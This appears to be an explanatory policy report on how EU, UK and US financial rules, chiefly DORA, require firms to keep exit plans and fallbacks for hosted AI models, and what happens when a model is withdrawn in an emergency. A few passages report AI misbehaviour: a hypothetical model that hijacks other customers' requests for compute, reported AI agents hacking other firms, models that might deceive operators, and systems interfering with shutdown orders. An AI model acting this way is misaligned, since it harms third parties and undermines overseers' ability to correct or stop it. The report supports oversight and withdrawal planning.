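# Mandatory exit plans and fallback providers for firms that rely on AI services

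## Why dependence on AI services matters when a model must be withdrawn

An exit plan is a firm's documented plan for ending its use of a supplier while continuing the work that the supplier supports. Financial regulators require banks, insurers and similar firms to keep such plans for their important technology suppliers; the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets this requirement in the European Union. Firms usually leave a supplier for commercial or technical reasons, such as price, repeated outages or the supplier's bankruptcy. With AI, the reason can also be an emergency withdrawal, in which someone judges a model dangerous after thousands of firms have started using it and removes it from use at short notice.

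When a model is withdrawn, a firm that cannot work without it loses money, and in some lines of work people may come to harm. The firm therefore has good reason to oppose the withdrawal, or at least to ask for a delay. Requiring such firms to keep a tested alternative ready might reduce their losses and so make them less likely to object. Whether this would work depends on how firms come to rely on a model, who can withdraw it, and how much else becomes unavailable at the same time.

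### How a firm comes to depend on a model

Firms that use the most advanced models seldom hold a copy. Each model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, stored on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The firm's software sends a request over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a standard channel between two programs, and receives an answer. The provider is the company that supplies the model, or the computing service through which the firm reaches it. The deployer is the firm that uses the model in its own work or products. Because the provider's machines must accept every request, requests fail once the provider removes the model, and whatever the deployer has built on the answers stops working.

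Withdrawing a model can stop quite ordinary work. NDTV, an Indian news outlet, listed customer support, software development, analytics, internal knowledge bases and decision support among the activities that companies now run on AI models. Some of the dependence is indirect. Indian IT companies have built systems for clients abroad on models from a handful of American developers, so a client can lose a service because of a decision at a company with which it has no contract. Chandrakant Agrawal, who heads AppSquadz, told the outlet that firms lose more than a feature in such a case, because they have redesigned entire processes around the AI. The article is better evidence of which activities stop than of how much firms lose, because it quoted executives, some of whom sell technology or security services, and gave no figures for losses.

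A fallback is whatever takes over when the model is unavailable, whether another model, ordinary software, or people. A fallback provider is a second AI supplier whose model can take over from the first. People probably become a less reliable fallback over time, because a firm that has redesigned a process around AI may no longer employ anyone who remembers how to do the work by hand.

In exit planning, a planned exit follows an agreed timetable with the supplier's cooperation, while a stressed exit is one in which the firm must leave suddenly because the supplier has failed or can no longer serve it. An emergency withdrawal is a stressed exit in which only the model is unavailable. The supplier may still be solvent, reachable and running its computers normally.

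Most of this does not apply to open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and run it without the developer's continuing permission, so the developer cannot shut it down. A cloud company can still shut down copies on its own machines, but not copies on a deployer's own hardware.

### Who can withdraw a model

A developer can withdraw a model without being ordered to. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists what a developer can do if it finds a danger after release: block particular users, limit how much anyone uses the model, disable features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. Developers have shut models down for reasons much less serious than catastrophe. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model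 that made things up, after three days.

A government can also order a withdrawal, sometimes with powers that legislators wrote for another purpose. In June 2026 the United States used export controls this way, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Some members of Congress want a dedicated power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and loss of control. The company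 could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a danger found only in a laboratory would not trigger the power.

Third, a regulator may act under a statute that already provides for withdrawal. The clearest case is Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The European Commission "may request" a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where "necessary and appropriate". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, whose changes are described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 93 did not change. The European Commission's *Article 93*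 page gives the text as of July 27, 2026 and marks no amendment. The power has applied since August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026) had pointed out in May, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, that the Omnibus would delay the rules for high-risk AI systems without moving that date.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request to withdraw a model risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure takes time. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it may accept binding commitments instead of a withdrawal. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. Neither Article 101 nor the article on withdrawal requests lets the Commission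 cut off access itself, so a provider willing to risk the fine could presumably keep a model running for some time.

The Commission has begun to use its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act. Its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that it could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to an AFP report quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A month later Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in such cases, so the limits of the Commission's power to withdraw models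 are still unsettled.

### Three scopes of withdrawal

For a deployer, how much disappears matters at least as much as who gave the order.

A one-model withdrawal removes a single model, or a few close versions of it, and leaves the provider's other models running. After the American order of June 2026, for example, Anthropic's other models stayed available. The deployer can move to an older or smaller model under the same contract and through the same API. This is the easiest switch, but it can still fail. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a replacement that has a lower input limit, so any request above that limit fails.

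A provider-wide withdrawal removes everything that one provider offers. It could result from a legal order against the company, a break-in at its data centres, or doubt about its other models. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the last of these with an invented case in which a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model hijacks requests that other customers are sending to other copies of it. The developer first cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users, then finds that their requests are being hijacked too, and shuts the model down completely before dawn. It also declines to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether the older ones could do the same. Neither priority status nor a plan to return to last year's version would help a customer in that situation, so the customer needs a fallback provider or a way of working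 without AI.

A class-wide withdrawal removes similar models from every provider because of a danger that lies in something they share, such as their size or design. O'Brien and colleagues note that a dangerous capability found in one model may well be present in most models above a certain size. In their hypothetical case, the developer presses the whole industry to cut internet access for existing models trained with more than 70 percent of the computing power used for the dangerous one, and to release no new models above that threshold, until someone has devised a suitable test. A deployer whose fallback is a comparable model from a competitor would lose both its service and its backup to a single event, which engineers call a common-cause failure. It would be left with weaker models, ordinary software and people.

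An open-weight model does not avoid this problem if it belongs to the dangerous class. It would keep running on the deployer's own machines, which is what the withdrawal is meant to stop.

A second provider protects a deployer when a single model or all of one provider's models are withdrawn, but it offers little protection when a whole class of models is withdrawn across providers. This limitation matters because the most serious discoveries about AI, such as finding that models of a certain kind deceive their operators, are plausibly the ones that would call for a class-wide response.

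### The proposal that developers and users agree on fallbacks

The idea of preparing users for a model's withdrawal, in its present form, comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who refer readers to a Microsoft policy paper of the same year for more detail. They recommend that developers work out fallback options with the firms that build on their models, mainly for safety-critical uses. The options are to keep access open for a short list of essential users, return to a previous model, switch to software without AI, or hand the work to human operators. The contract or terms of use should require such a plan and include a clause that protects the developer when it restricts the model. Guarantees of uninterrupted service should make an exception for emergencies, so that the developer is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model. When it withdraws a model, the developer should contact safety-critical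 customers first.

The authors had two reasons for this. A sudden shutdown could harm users, and in certain industries it might cause deaths. They also warn that as more firms adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work, customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators will give the developer stronger reasons to leave it running. Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because hardly anything depended on them yet. But they are only two cases, both embarrassing products that had only just launched, so they illustrate the worry but do little to test it.

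The paper places the duty in a contract between two companies. It leaves questions for later research, including whether regulators could use their existing powers to require fallbacks in high-risk industries. It also suggests that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, restricting the use of AI from the beginning could be safer than relying on a backup.

Parts of the proposal have since reached Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives bill includes a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", whose measures include moving operations that depend on an AI system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring the framework, and the requirement would apply to AI companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue. A hospital or bank that only uses the model would have no new duty to keep a fallback,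 but it would be entitled to notice of a withdrawal under the bill "to the extent practicable".

Deployers themselves have mostly received advice since 2023. Agrawal, in the same NDTV article, recommended that companies map where they depend on AI, keep relationships with several model suppliers, and put a layer of software between their own systems and the model so that they can change suppliers. These steps are voluntary. Financial regulation, by contrast, already obliges firms to plan their exit from a supplier, so it is the natural place to look for a template for a binding rule.

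### The argument as a chain

The case for mandatory fallbacks has four steps. A rule makes firms write exit plans, the plans lead to fallbacks that work, and the fallbacks reduce the firms' losses if a model is withdrawn. Firms that stand to lose less then resist less when a developer or a government wants to withdraw a dangerous model.

Any of these links can fail. A rule may cover banks but not the software companies, hospitals and retailers that use the same model. A plan may exist only on paper. O'Brien and colleagues concede that even where a contract requires a backup, the deployer may ignore the requirement or build something inadequate. A fallback that worked well in a test may be useless in a class-wide withdrawal, or may fail because thousands of other firms switch to the same provider at the same time.

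The link between smaller losses and weaker opposition is the least certain of the four. O'Brien and colleagues argue that dependence makes a developer more reluctant to withdraw a model. It seems natural to infer that less dependence would make withdrawal easier, but deployers can object for reasons that have little to do with their own losses, such as thinking the evidence of danger is poor. The developer may also be reluctant for its own reasons. O'Brien and colleagues list the permanent loss of customers to a competitor among the costs that may deter a developer from withdrawing a model. A deployer with a tested fallback provider can switch in an afternoon, so the preparation that makes deployers less opposed to a withdrawal could give the developer a new reason to avoid one.

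## What the rules require of a single firm

DORA's duty to plan an exit very probably covers a hosted AI model. In the EU, a bank must have a tested exit plan and know what its alternatives are. But neither EU law nor the British and American guidance for banks contains a general duty to keep a second provider on standby.

### From outsourcing guidelines to DORA

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervisors, issued guidelines on outsourcing in February 2019. They covered outsourcing in a narrow sense, which Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) describes as a supplier doing something the firm would otherwise do itself. The EBA expected banks to have a documented exit strategy for suppliers that supported important work, to identify alternatives, and to test their exit plans "where appropriate". Such guidelines are less binding than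 legislation. Firms must make every effort to follow them, but a national supervisor can decline to apply them if it explains why.

DORA, a binding regulation that has applied since January 2025, imposes similar duties, but only for firms' arrangements with technology suppliers. The official text on EUR-Lex lists twenty kinds of financial firm that must comply, including banks, insurers, payment companies, trading venues and crypto-asset businesses. It exempts some smaller firms, such as insurance brokers below a certain size, and does not cover hospitals or retailers.

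The EBA has rewritten its guidelines to cover services other than technology. The EBA (2025) opened a consultation on a draft on July 8, 2025, and published the final text on September 18, 2026. As of November 24, the text had no application date, according to Legal 500, because the EBA must first have it translated into all the EU's official languages. The 2019 guidelines remain in place until the new text applies. From that date, the new text will cover every contract a firm signs, reviews or amends, according to Mondaq's *Third-party Risk Management*, and firms will have two years to fix their existing contracts for critical or important functions.

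The new EBA guidelines change very little for a bank that buys access to an AI model. Mondaq's *Final EBA Guidelines On The Sound Management Of Third-party Risk* points out that the guidelines expressly exclude information and communication technology (ICT) services, which stay under DORA.

The new guidelines do matter when a supplier sells a mix of human work and software. Suppose a bank hires a company to answer its phones, and the company's staff rely on a hosted AI model. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) warns that the bank will have to judge whether the technology is a large enough part of the service for DORA to apply as well. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements*, a commentary on the 2025 draft, called the separation between technology services and other services "practically unmanageable" and objected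 that the bank alone is responsible for classifying each service correctly.

A mistake here may make little difference to exit planning, since the new guidelines also call for detailed exit plans where a supplier supports a critical or important function. Under the same guidelines, the bank should record any technology subcontractor that effectively underpins such a service, so the phone company's AI provider should at least appear in the bank's register. National supervisors are making similar changes. Dillon Eustace's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) reports that on October 8, 2026 the Central Bank of Ireland opened a consultation on third-party risk guidance that would replace its 2021 outsourcing guidance.

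### Whether a hosted AI model is an ICT service

DORA's supplier rules apply to "ICT services", which Article 3 defines as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to users on an ongoing basis. The definition does not mention AI, but a hosted model seems to meet every part of it, because a bank receives the model's answers through the provider's computers, under a contract that usually runs for months or years.

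The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, support this reading. Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), an unofficial edition, prints the relevant ones beside the article. Recital 35 calls for a broad reading of the definition and excludes only traditional analogue telephone services. Recital 63 names cloud computing, software and data analytics companies among the suppliers the regulation should cover. Recitals create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. It is hard to imagine a reading that includes data analytics but excludes language models.

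If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it probably has no supplier to exit from, because nobody provides an ongoing service once the files are downloaded. The model would instead be what Article 3 calls an ICT asset, meaning software or hardware that the firm uses, and the bank's general duties on backup and continuity would apply. If the bank rents cloud machines to run the model, the cloud service is an ICT service and the exit plan covers the cloud company.

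Exit planning is more awkward when a bank uses a model through another company's software, because the bank's contract is with the software vendor and the AI developer is a subcontractor. DORA requires the contract to state whether the vendor may subcontract work that supports a critical or important function, and if it may, the bank must weigh the risks. But the duty to plan an exit applies to the bank's own contract. A bank could plan thoroughly for replacing its vendor with a competitor, then discover when the model is withdrawn that the competitor's product runs on the same one.

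### Termination and exit under Article 28

DORA's strictest duties apply only where an ICT service supports a "critical or important function". This is the EU's term for an activity whose disruption would seriously harm a financial firm, its services or its legal compliance. The firm itself decides whether the service supports such a function before it signs a contract. It must tell its supervisor in good time if a function becomes critical or important later.

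Article 28(7) requires that a firm be able to terminate any ICT contract, important or not, if the supplier seriously breaches the law or the contract, if monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the supplier's performance, if the supplier's own risk management proves weak, or if the arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the firm properly. The emergency withdrawal of a model would probably give a bank grounds to terminate, because the provision on altered performance includes "material changes" that affect the arrangement. But the right to terminate would be of little use during the emergency, because it helps customers who are stuck with a supplier, and the bank would already have lost the model.

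Article 28(8) requires firms to have an exit strategy for services that support critical or important functions. The strategy must allow for the provider's failure, a decline in quality, disruption because the provider does not deliver, any material risk to the continued use of the service, and termination on the grounds above. This wording is wide enough to include a government order or a product that turns out to be dangerous, though it mentions neither, because a provider that switches off a model for either reason has stopped delivering it.

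The firm must be able to leave its provider without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming the service its clients receive. It needs a comprehensive, documented exit plan, which it must test sufficiently and review periodically. It must identify alternatives and prepare to move the service and the data to another provider or bring them in-house. It must also have "appropriate contingency measures" to keep the business going if one of the listed events happens.

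The last of these duties probably matters most in an emergency withdrawal. The rest of Article 28(8) is about exiting a contract, but the contract may stay in force when only one model is withdrawn, as in June 2026, when Anthropic's other models stayed available. A bank in that position might never activate its exit plan and would depend on its contingency measures and its ordinary continuity plan.

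Article 11 requires a firm to test its continuity plan at least once a year for the systems behind all of its functions, and again after any substantive change to a system that supports a critical or important function (EUR-Lex). AI providers often replace their models, so a bank that moves an important process to a new version may have to test again.

How much testing of the exit plan is "sufficient" depends on the firm's size, its risks and the complexity of its business, under the regulation's general principle of proportionality, to which Article 28(8) refers. The article does not specify whether the firm must run the work on the alternative or whether managers can just discuss the plan in a meeting. Practice varies a good deal between firms.

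### Concentration risk under Article 29

Concentration risk is the danger of one firm, or many firms, depending on the same few suppliers. Article 29 of DORA covers this risk for the single firm, while a separate part of DORA covers direct oversight of suppliers on which much of the financial sector depends. Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether it would end up with several such contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected suppliers. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers.

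This rule requires a bank to consider how difficult its AI provider would be to replace. The bank can still sign with a provider it finds difficult to replace if it records that the benefits outweigh the risk.

The test also covers the wrong kind of connection, at least for a class-wide withdrawal. "Closely connected" most naturally means that two suppliers have common owners or a similar business tie. A bank whose main and backup models came from competitors would look well diversified under Article 29, even if both models shared the dangerous feature.

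Article 29 comes closest to addressing the risk of foreign government action in its rules on suppliers outside the EU. The firm must consider the supplier's compliance with EU data protection rules and "the effective enforcement of the law in that third country". The enforcement requirement presumably protects a bank that may need a foreign court to uphold its contract. It is a poor fit for the events of June 2026, when European customers lost the models because American authorities were enforcing American law effectively.

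### Contract terms and transition periods under Article 30

Article 30 requires every ICT contract to cover the return of the firm's data if the supplier becomes insolvent, closes the business or loses the contract. The contract must also set out termination rights, minimum notice periods, and the supplier's duty to help when an incident affects the service. If it supports a critical or important function, it must also include precise performance targets, a duty on the supplier to report anything that might materially affect its ability to deliver, and a requirement for the supplier to have tested contingency plans.

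It also needs a "mandatory adequate transition period", during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves to another provider or to its own solution. The length should suit the complexity of the service. According to Recital 74, which Springlex reproduces, the period is meant to reduce the risk of disruption and allow the firm to switch effectively.

A contractual transition period is valuable in a planned exit, such as when a bank decides to leave an AI provider that has doubled its prices. If the contract gives the bank a six-month transition, the bank can keep using the old model while its engineers connect and check a new one, and customers may not notice anything.

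The arrangement depends on a supplier that is both able and legally allowed to continue. If a government forbids supply, the provider would break the law by serving the bank, even though its machines still work, and their contract cannot override the prohibition. Legal systems generally excuse a supplier from performing when performance has become illegal, so the bank might not be able to claim damages. Any damages would arrive long after the bank needed the model. The provider's contingency plan would not help if it only moves the same prohibited model to another data centre.

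A developer that withdraws a model voluntarily has no order to excuse it from its contracts. It might conclude that its model is dangerous and want to shut it down today, when its contract with a bank promises continued service for months. Article 30 contains no exception for emergencies. Whether the promise would apply depends on the contract's wording and on whether removing one model amounts to ending the service, but the bank could at least argue that the developer must keep the model running. O'Brien and colleagues recommended an emergency exception to guarantees of uninterrupted service. Without one, a contract term meant to protect banks could add to the pressure on a developer to leave a dangerous model in use.

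Careful contract drafting could avoid much of this conflict. Article 30 refers to continuing "the respective functions, or ICT services" and does not require a particular product version. A contract could plausibly let the developer withdraw a dangerous model at once if it supplied a safe substitute for the rest of the transition period. This would work when the developer had a suitable older model, but not in a provider-wide withdrawal.

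### Whether any of this requires a second provider

Article 6(9) of DORA says that firms "may" define a multi-vendor strategy, but does not require them to. Even a firm that adopts one only has to show its main dependencies and explain its mix of suppliers, and the explanation could be that one supplier does the job best.

The regulation can arguably be read more strictly. Article 28(8) says that a firm must be able to leave a provider without disruption to its business. Taken literally, if a model may become unavailable overnight, only a fallback that is already working could meet that standard. Other articles support this reading. Article 11 requires firms to design their systems with adequate redundancy for all critical components, and Article 12 requires all but the very smallest to maintain redundant ICT capacity. The yearly tests must include switching from the main infrastructure to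 the spare capacity. On this reading, if an AI model is a critical component of a bank's lending, the bank needs a spare model.

This reading probably goes too far. If firms already had to keep a second provider running, it would be odd for Article 28(8) to require only that they identify alternatives and prepare transition plans, for Article 29 to require them to weigh the costs of using different suppliers, and for Article 6(9) to make a multi-vendor strategy optional. The provisions on redundancy also don't require the spare capacity to come from a different provider. A provider that can serve the same model from two data centres offers redundancy against a fire or a power cut, but not against a withdrawal.

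DORA requires central securities depositories, the institutions that record and transfer ownership of shares and bonds, to keep a working fallback. Under Article 12(5), a depository must maintain at least one secondary processing site, far enough from the main site to have "a distinct risk profile". The site must be able to continue critical functions, and staff must have immediate access to it. The duty applies only to depositories, and it addresses dangers local to a building.

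The rules probably require an ordinary bank to have only a tested exit plan, a list of realistic alternatives, and contingency measures that suit its size and risks. Those measures may consist of staff who take over the work. A supervisor could still use the broad wording about disruption to press a particular bank for more.

### British and American guidance

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets out what it expects of firms in its supervisory statement *SS2/21*. The PRA expects a firm to have a documented exit strategy for every material outsourcing arrangement, and to distinguish between stressed and planned exits. DORA does not draw this distinction explicitly. The PRA's chapter on exit plans deals mainly with continuity and stressed exits.

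An exit plan succeeds if the firm can keep delivering its important services within its impact tolerances, which are limits the firm sets in advance on how much disruption to a service would be tolerable. If a bank has decided it can go two days without making lending decisions, a plan that takes two months to replace the AI model it uses for them is too slow. The plan should also define a successful exit in measurable terms, such as cost, time and functionality.

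The PRA states that it does not prescribe a form of exit. A firm may bring the work back in-house, transfer it to "an alternative or back-up service provider", or do something else that works. For cloud services, the statement lists back-up vendors as one option alongside several data centres, a mixture of the firm's own machines and the cloud, and the ability to bring applications back in-house, and says these options have no hierarchy. The PRA comes closest to requiring a standby when significant firms move their core banking platform to the cloud. It "may expect" these firms to adopt one or more of the most resilient options available, which need not include a second supplier.

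Some of its practical advice would transfer well to AI. Firms should start on the exit plan before they sign, when they are already comparing suppliers and can note which losing bidders might serve as replacements. They should estimate the cost, staff and time an exit would take, and test the stressed part of the plan as soon as is practical. In a 2019 review of insurers that had outsourced the administration of their policies, the PRA found that some planned to act together with other customers of the same supplier if it failed. That is sensible when an administration company goes bankrupt, but with AI it might lead a group of insurers to move to the same replacement model in the same week.

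The PRA suggests that firms might use escrow as a temporary measure. In escrow, a third party holds a copy of the technology and releases it if the supplier fails. This is an obvious remedy when a supplier goes bankrupt, and a bank might want the same protection for an AI model. But if the developer withdraws the model in an emergency, a copy that customers can keep running would defeat the purpose of the withdrawal.

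The Bank of England's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026) is a revised version of the UK statement and takes effect on March 18, 2027. It accompanies the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026), a policy statement about how firms report operational incidents and their material arrangements with third parties. The reporting could help the authorities see which firms depend on the same AI provider.

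American guidance is looser. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It covers a relationship from planning and choosing a supplier through to termination, and it suggests that a bank consider in advance whether it could move the work to another company, bring it in-house or stop doing it. The agencies stated that the guidance does not have the force of law. It leaves banks to decide whether a standby supplier is worth the money.

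### Supervisory guidance written for AI

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, issued guidance on December 18, 2025 about the technology risks that arise when financial firms use AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI* says the guidance is intended to help firms apply DORA and is addressed particularly to banks and larger insurers. According to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), firms must bring AI systems, especially large language models, fully into their existing arrangements for governance, testing and supplier risk.

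BaFin's guidance is not binding, so a German bank's duty to plan an exit from an AI provider still comes from DORA. But the guidance shows that BaFin, as supervisor, considers AI to be covered by DORA, which makes it harder for a bank to argue that a chatbot is too new or unusual for the ordinary rules.

BaFin also asks firms to treat AI as a matter for senior management. According to Mondaq's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, a reprint of the Jones Day article, firms should have an AI strategy that management has approved, particularly where AI supports critical or important functions. The strategy should match a technology plan that covers resources, capacity and investment, and a bank could budget for a fallback in that plan. The guidance includes a case study of an institution that runs a language-model assistant on different infrastructures, and the choice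 of infrastructure also matters for exit.

### One bank with two models

Suppose a medium-sized bank in the EU uses two hosted models from the same provider. One drafts replies to customers, and an employee checks each reply before sending it. The other reads loan applications and assesses whether the applicant is likely to repay. Both are digital services that the bank receives continuously, so they are ICT services under DORA.

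The bank must now decide which of its functions are critical or important. Lending is the easier one to classify. If the bank could not assess applicants, it could not responsibly make new loans and would lose income. If it assessed them badly, it could break the rules on sound lending. Either effect, if serious enough, would make lending a critical or important function.

Answering letters probably does not qualify, as long as employees can write the replies themselves, if more slowly. It could qualify if the letters include complaints that the bank must answer by a legal deadline and could not answer in time without the model. If the bank classifies lending as critical or important and correspondence as neither, DORA's main duties apply as follows.

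| Duty under DORA | Model that drafts replies | Model that assesses credit |
|---|---|---|
| Record the contract in the register, Article 28(3) | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the supplier and the risks before signing, Article 28(4) | Yes | Yes |
| Secure rights to terminate, Article 28(7) | Yes | Yes |
| Agree basic contract terms, including return of data, Article 30(2) | Yes | Yes |
| Test continuity plans at least yearly, Article 11(6) | Yes | Yes |
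| Tell the supervisor about the planned contract, Article 28(3) | No | Yes |
| Assess how easily another supplier could take over, Article 29(1) | No | Yes |
| Agree a transition period, Article 30(3) | No | Yes |
| Keep a tested exit plan and identify alternatives, Article 28(8) | No | Yes |
| Keep a second provider on standby | No | No |

The classification can go out of date. When the bank first adopts the drafting model, it has plenty of people who can write letters, so it needs no exit plan. Over the next few years it cuts the team because the model does most of the drafting. Eventually the remaining employees can't handle the letters without the model, and correspondence becomes an important function. DORA then requires an exit plan, but the bank has already let go of the people who would have been the cheapest fallback.

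Now suppose a government orders the provider to stop supplying both models. Employees go back to writing letters, and a backlog builds up. For loans, the bank's exit plan is to move to a second AI provider, with which it has no contract yet. The bank estimates that the move would take ten weeks, including time to check that the new model judges applicants accurately. Until then, a small group of loan officers will handle urgent cases by hand. The bank's managers discussed the plan at a meeting in the spring and recorded the meeting as a test. The contract provides for a six-month transition period, but the provider cannot lawfully honour it.

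A supervisor might criticise the test as too limited, but the bank can otherwise fairly claim to have complied. It would still gain a great deal if someone persuaded the government to wait ten weeks.

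## How a fallback is built and tested

Under its plan, that bank would spend most of the ten weeks on work it could have done in advance, such as signing a contract with the second provider and checking how well the new model judges applicants. The amount of work depends on what the firm falls back to. The substitutes that are easiest to switch to also tend to become unavailable at the same time as the original.

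### From an older model to people

The closest substitute for a withdrawn model is an older one from the same provider. Engineers may only have to change the model's name, but the older model will usually do worse work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8 percent on programming tasks and the later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 percent with the same surrounding software. A firm that went back to the older model would have completed a little over two-thirds as many of these tasks. Many firms would probably lose less, because they would go back one version instead of several and use the model for easier work than programming, such as drafting letters.

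Providers also routinely retire older models. Kim (2026) notes in *When the Model Retires* that Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026. A firm that names an older model in its exit plan therefore has to keep checking that the provider still offers it.

A fallback model from another provider takes more preparation than one from the same provider, because the firm needs a second contract and has to adapt its software. But it protects the firm if all of the first provider's models become unavailable, unless both providers depend on the same cloud company.

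An open-weight model that the firm runs itself would keep working even if every outside AI provider cut the firm off. The firm needs suitable computers and people who can maintain them, and the cost pushes it towards smaller, usually weaker models. If a whole class of models were withdrawn because of a dangerous capability, that weakness could be an advantage, because a small model is less likely to have that capability.

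Ordinary software can do some of the work that firms now give to AI. A bank can assess loans with a scorecard, a fixed formula that adds and subtracts points for things like income and missed payments. It can answer common letters from templates. Neither is much help with an unusual complaint, or with tasks the bank took on only because it had a language model.

People can handle the unusual complaint, but slowly, and only if the firm still employs enough of them who know how.

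| Fallback | Survives loss of one model | Survives loss of one provider | Survives loss of a whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Yes | No | Only if it falls outside the class |
| Another provider's model | Yes | Yes | Only if it falls outside the class |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Yes | Yes | Only if it falls outside the class |
| Ordinary software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
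| People | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Measuring a fallback

Two numbers describe how well a fallback protects a firm. Let t be the time from losing the original model until the fallback is doing the work, and let q be the share of the original's value that the fallback then keeps. A perfect fallback would have t = 0 and q = 1.

Suppose the bank's credit model assesses 400 loan applications a day. In a test, the second provider's model completes 360, and loan officers have to redo 5 percent of those, which leaves 342 usable assessments. If the bank cares about usable assessments, q is 342 divided by 400, or about 0.86. The loan officers alone might manage 40 urgent cases a day, a q of 0.1, but they can start the same morning. The bank's plan combines the two, so the bank would operate at 0.1 for ten weeks and then at 0.86.

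The firm has to decide what counts as value, and a careless choice will make the fallback look better than it is. If the bank counted assessments without checking how many were right, the second model would score 0.9. Cost matters too, since a fallback that does the same work at three times the price has not kept all of the value. q also differs from task to task, so a single figure for the whole firm would mean little.

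A fallback can also score above 1, usually when a firm replaces an old model with a newer one. In an emergency withdrawal, a firm is likely to have to replace a newer model with an older one, because the newest and most capable models are most likely to have a danger that nobody has seen before.

### Redirecting requests and rewriting prompts

The time t is measured from when the model becomes unavailable, but the firm can only react once somebody notices. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. In about 8 percent of the genuine replacements that two coders checked by hand, the application had hidden the failure. Some applications returned an empty result or an apology, and one that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.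 If a bank's credit software did something similar, the bank could base decisions on a meaningless answer for days.

Engineers then have to redirect the requests to the replacement model. Each request includes the name of the model that should answer it, and in 94 percent of the replacements Kim studied, programmers had written that name directly into the source code. In about a quarter of cases, they had to change it in three or more files. The usual remedy is a gateway, software that all the firm's requests pass through, so that engineers can redirect them in one place. Only 3 percent of the replacements were in applications that already had a gateway or something like it.

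Having a gateway made little difference to whether changes were made on time. In applications with a gateway, 70 percent of changes came after the model had shut down, compared with 72 percent in applications without one. A gateway lets a firm switch in minutes only if the firm has already prepared an alternative.

The new model will then receive prompts that the firm wrote for the old one. A prompt is the written instructions sent with a request, and firms often spend months adjusting theirs to suit one model. Whether the adjustments will work on another model is hard to predict. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for individual models on chess puzzles, then gave each prompt, unchanged, to the other models. The prompt tuned for Jev improved all seven others. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite produced the largest gain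 on its own model but made five of the others worse.

Other experiments also had mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percent on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in its prompts to the minimum. Two models' shortened prompts worked on all five other models, but another model's worked on none. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for a DeepSeek model usually helped two other models too, though less, and in a few cases did worse than the untuned originals.

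A firm that plans to fall back on a small open-weight model should be more cautious about reusing its prompts. *PMPO* (2025), which presents a method for tuning prompts, includes a test of models of different sizes on a navigation puzzle, using each other's prompts. A very small DeepSeek model got 77 percent right with its own prompt and 58 percent with one tuned for a model about twenty times its size. But a medium-sized Llama model did better with the large model's prompt than with its own, so size is only a rough guide to how well a prompt will transfer.

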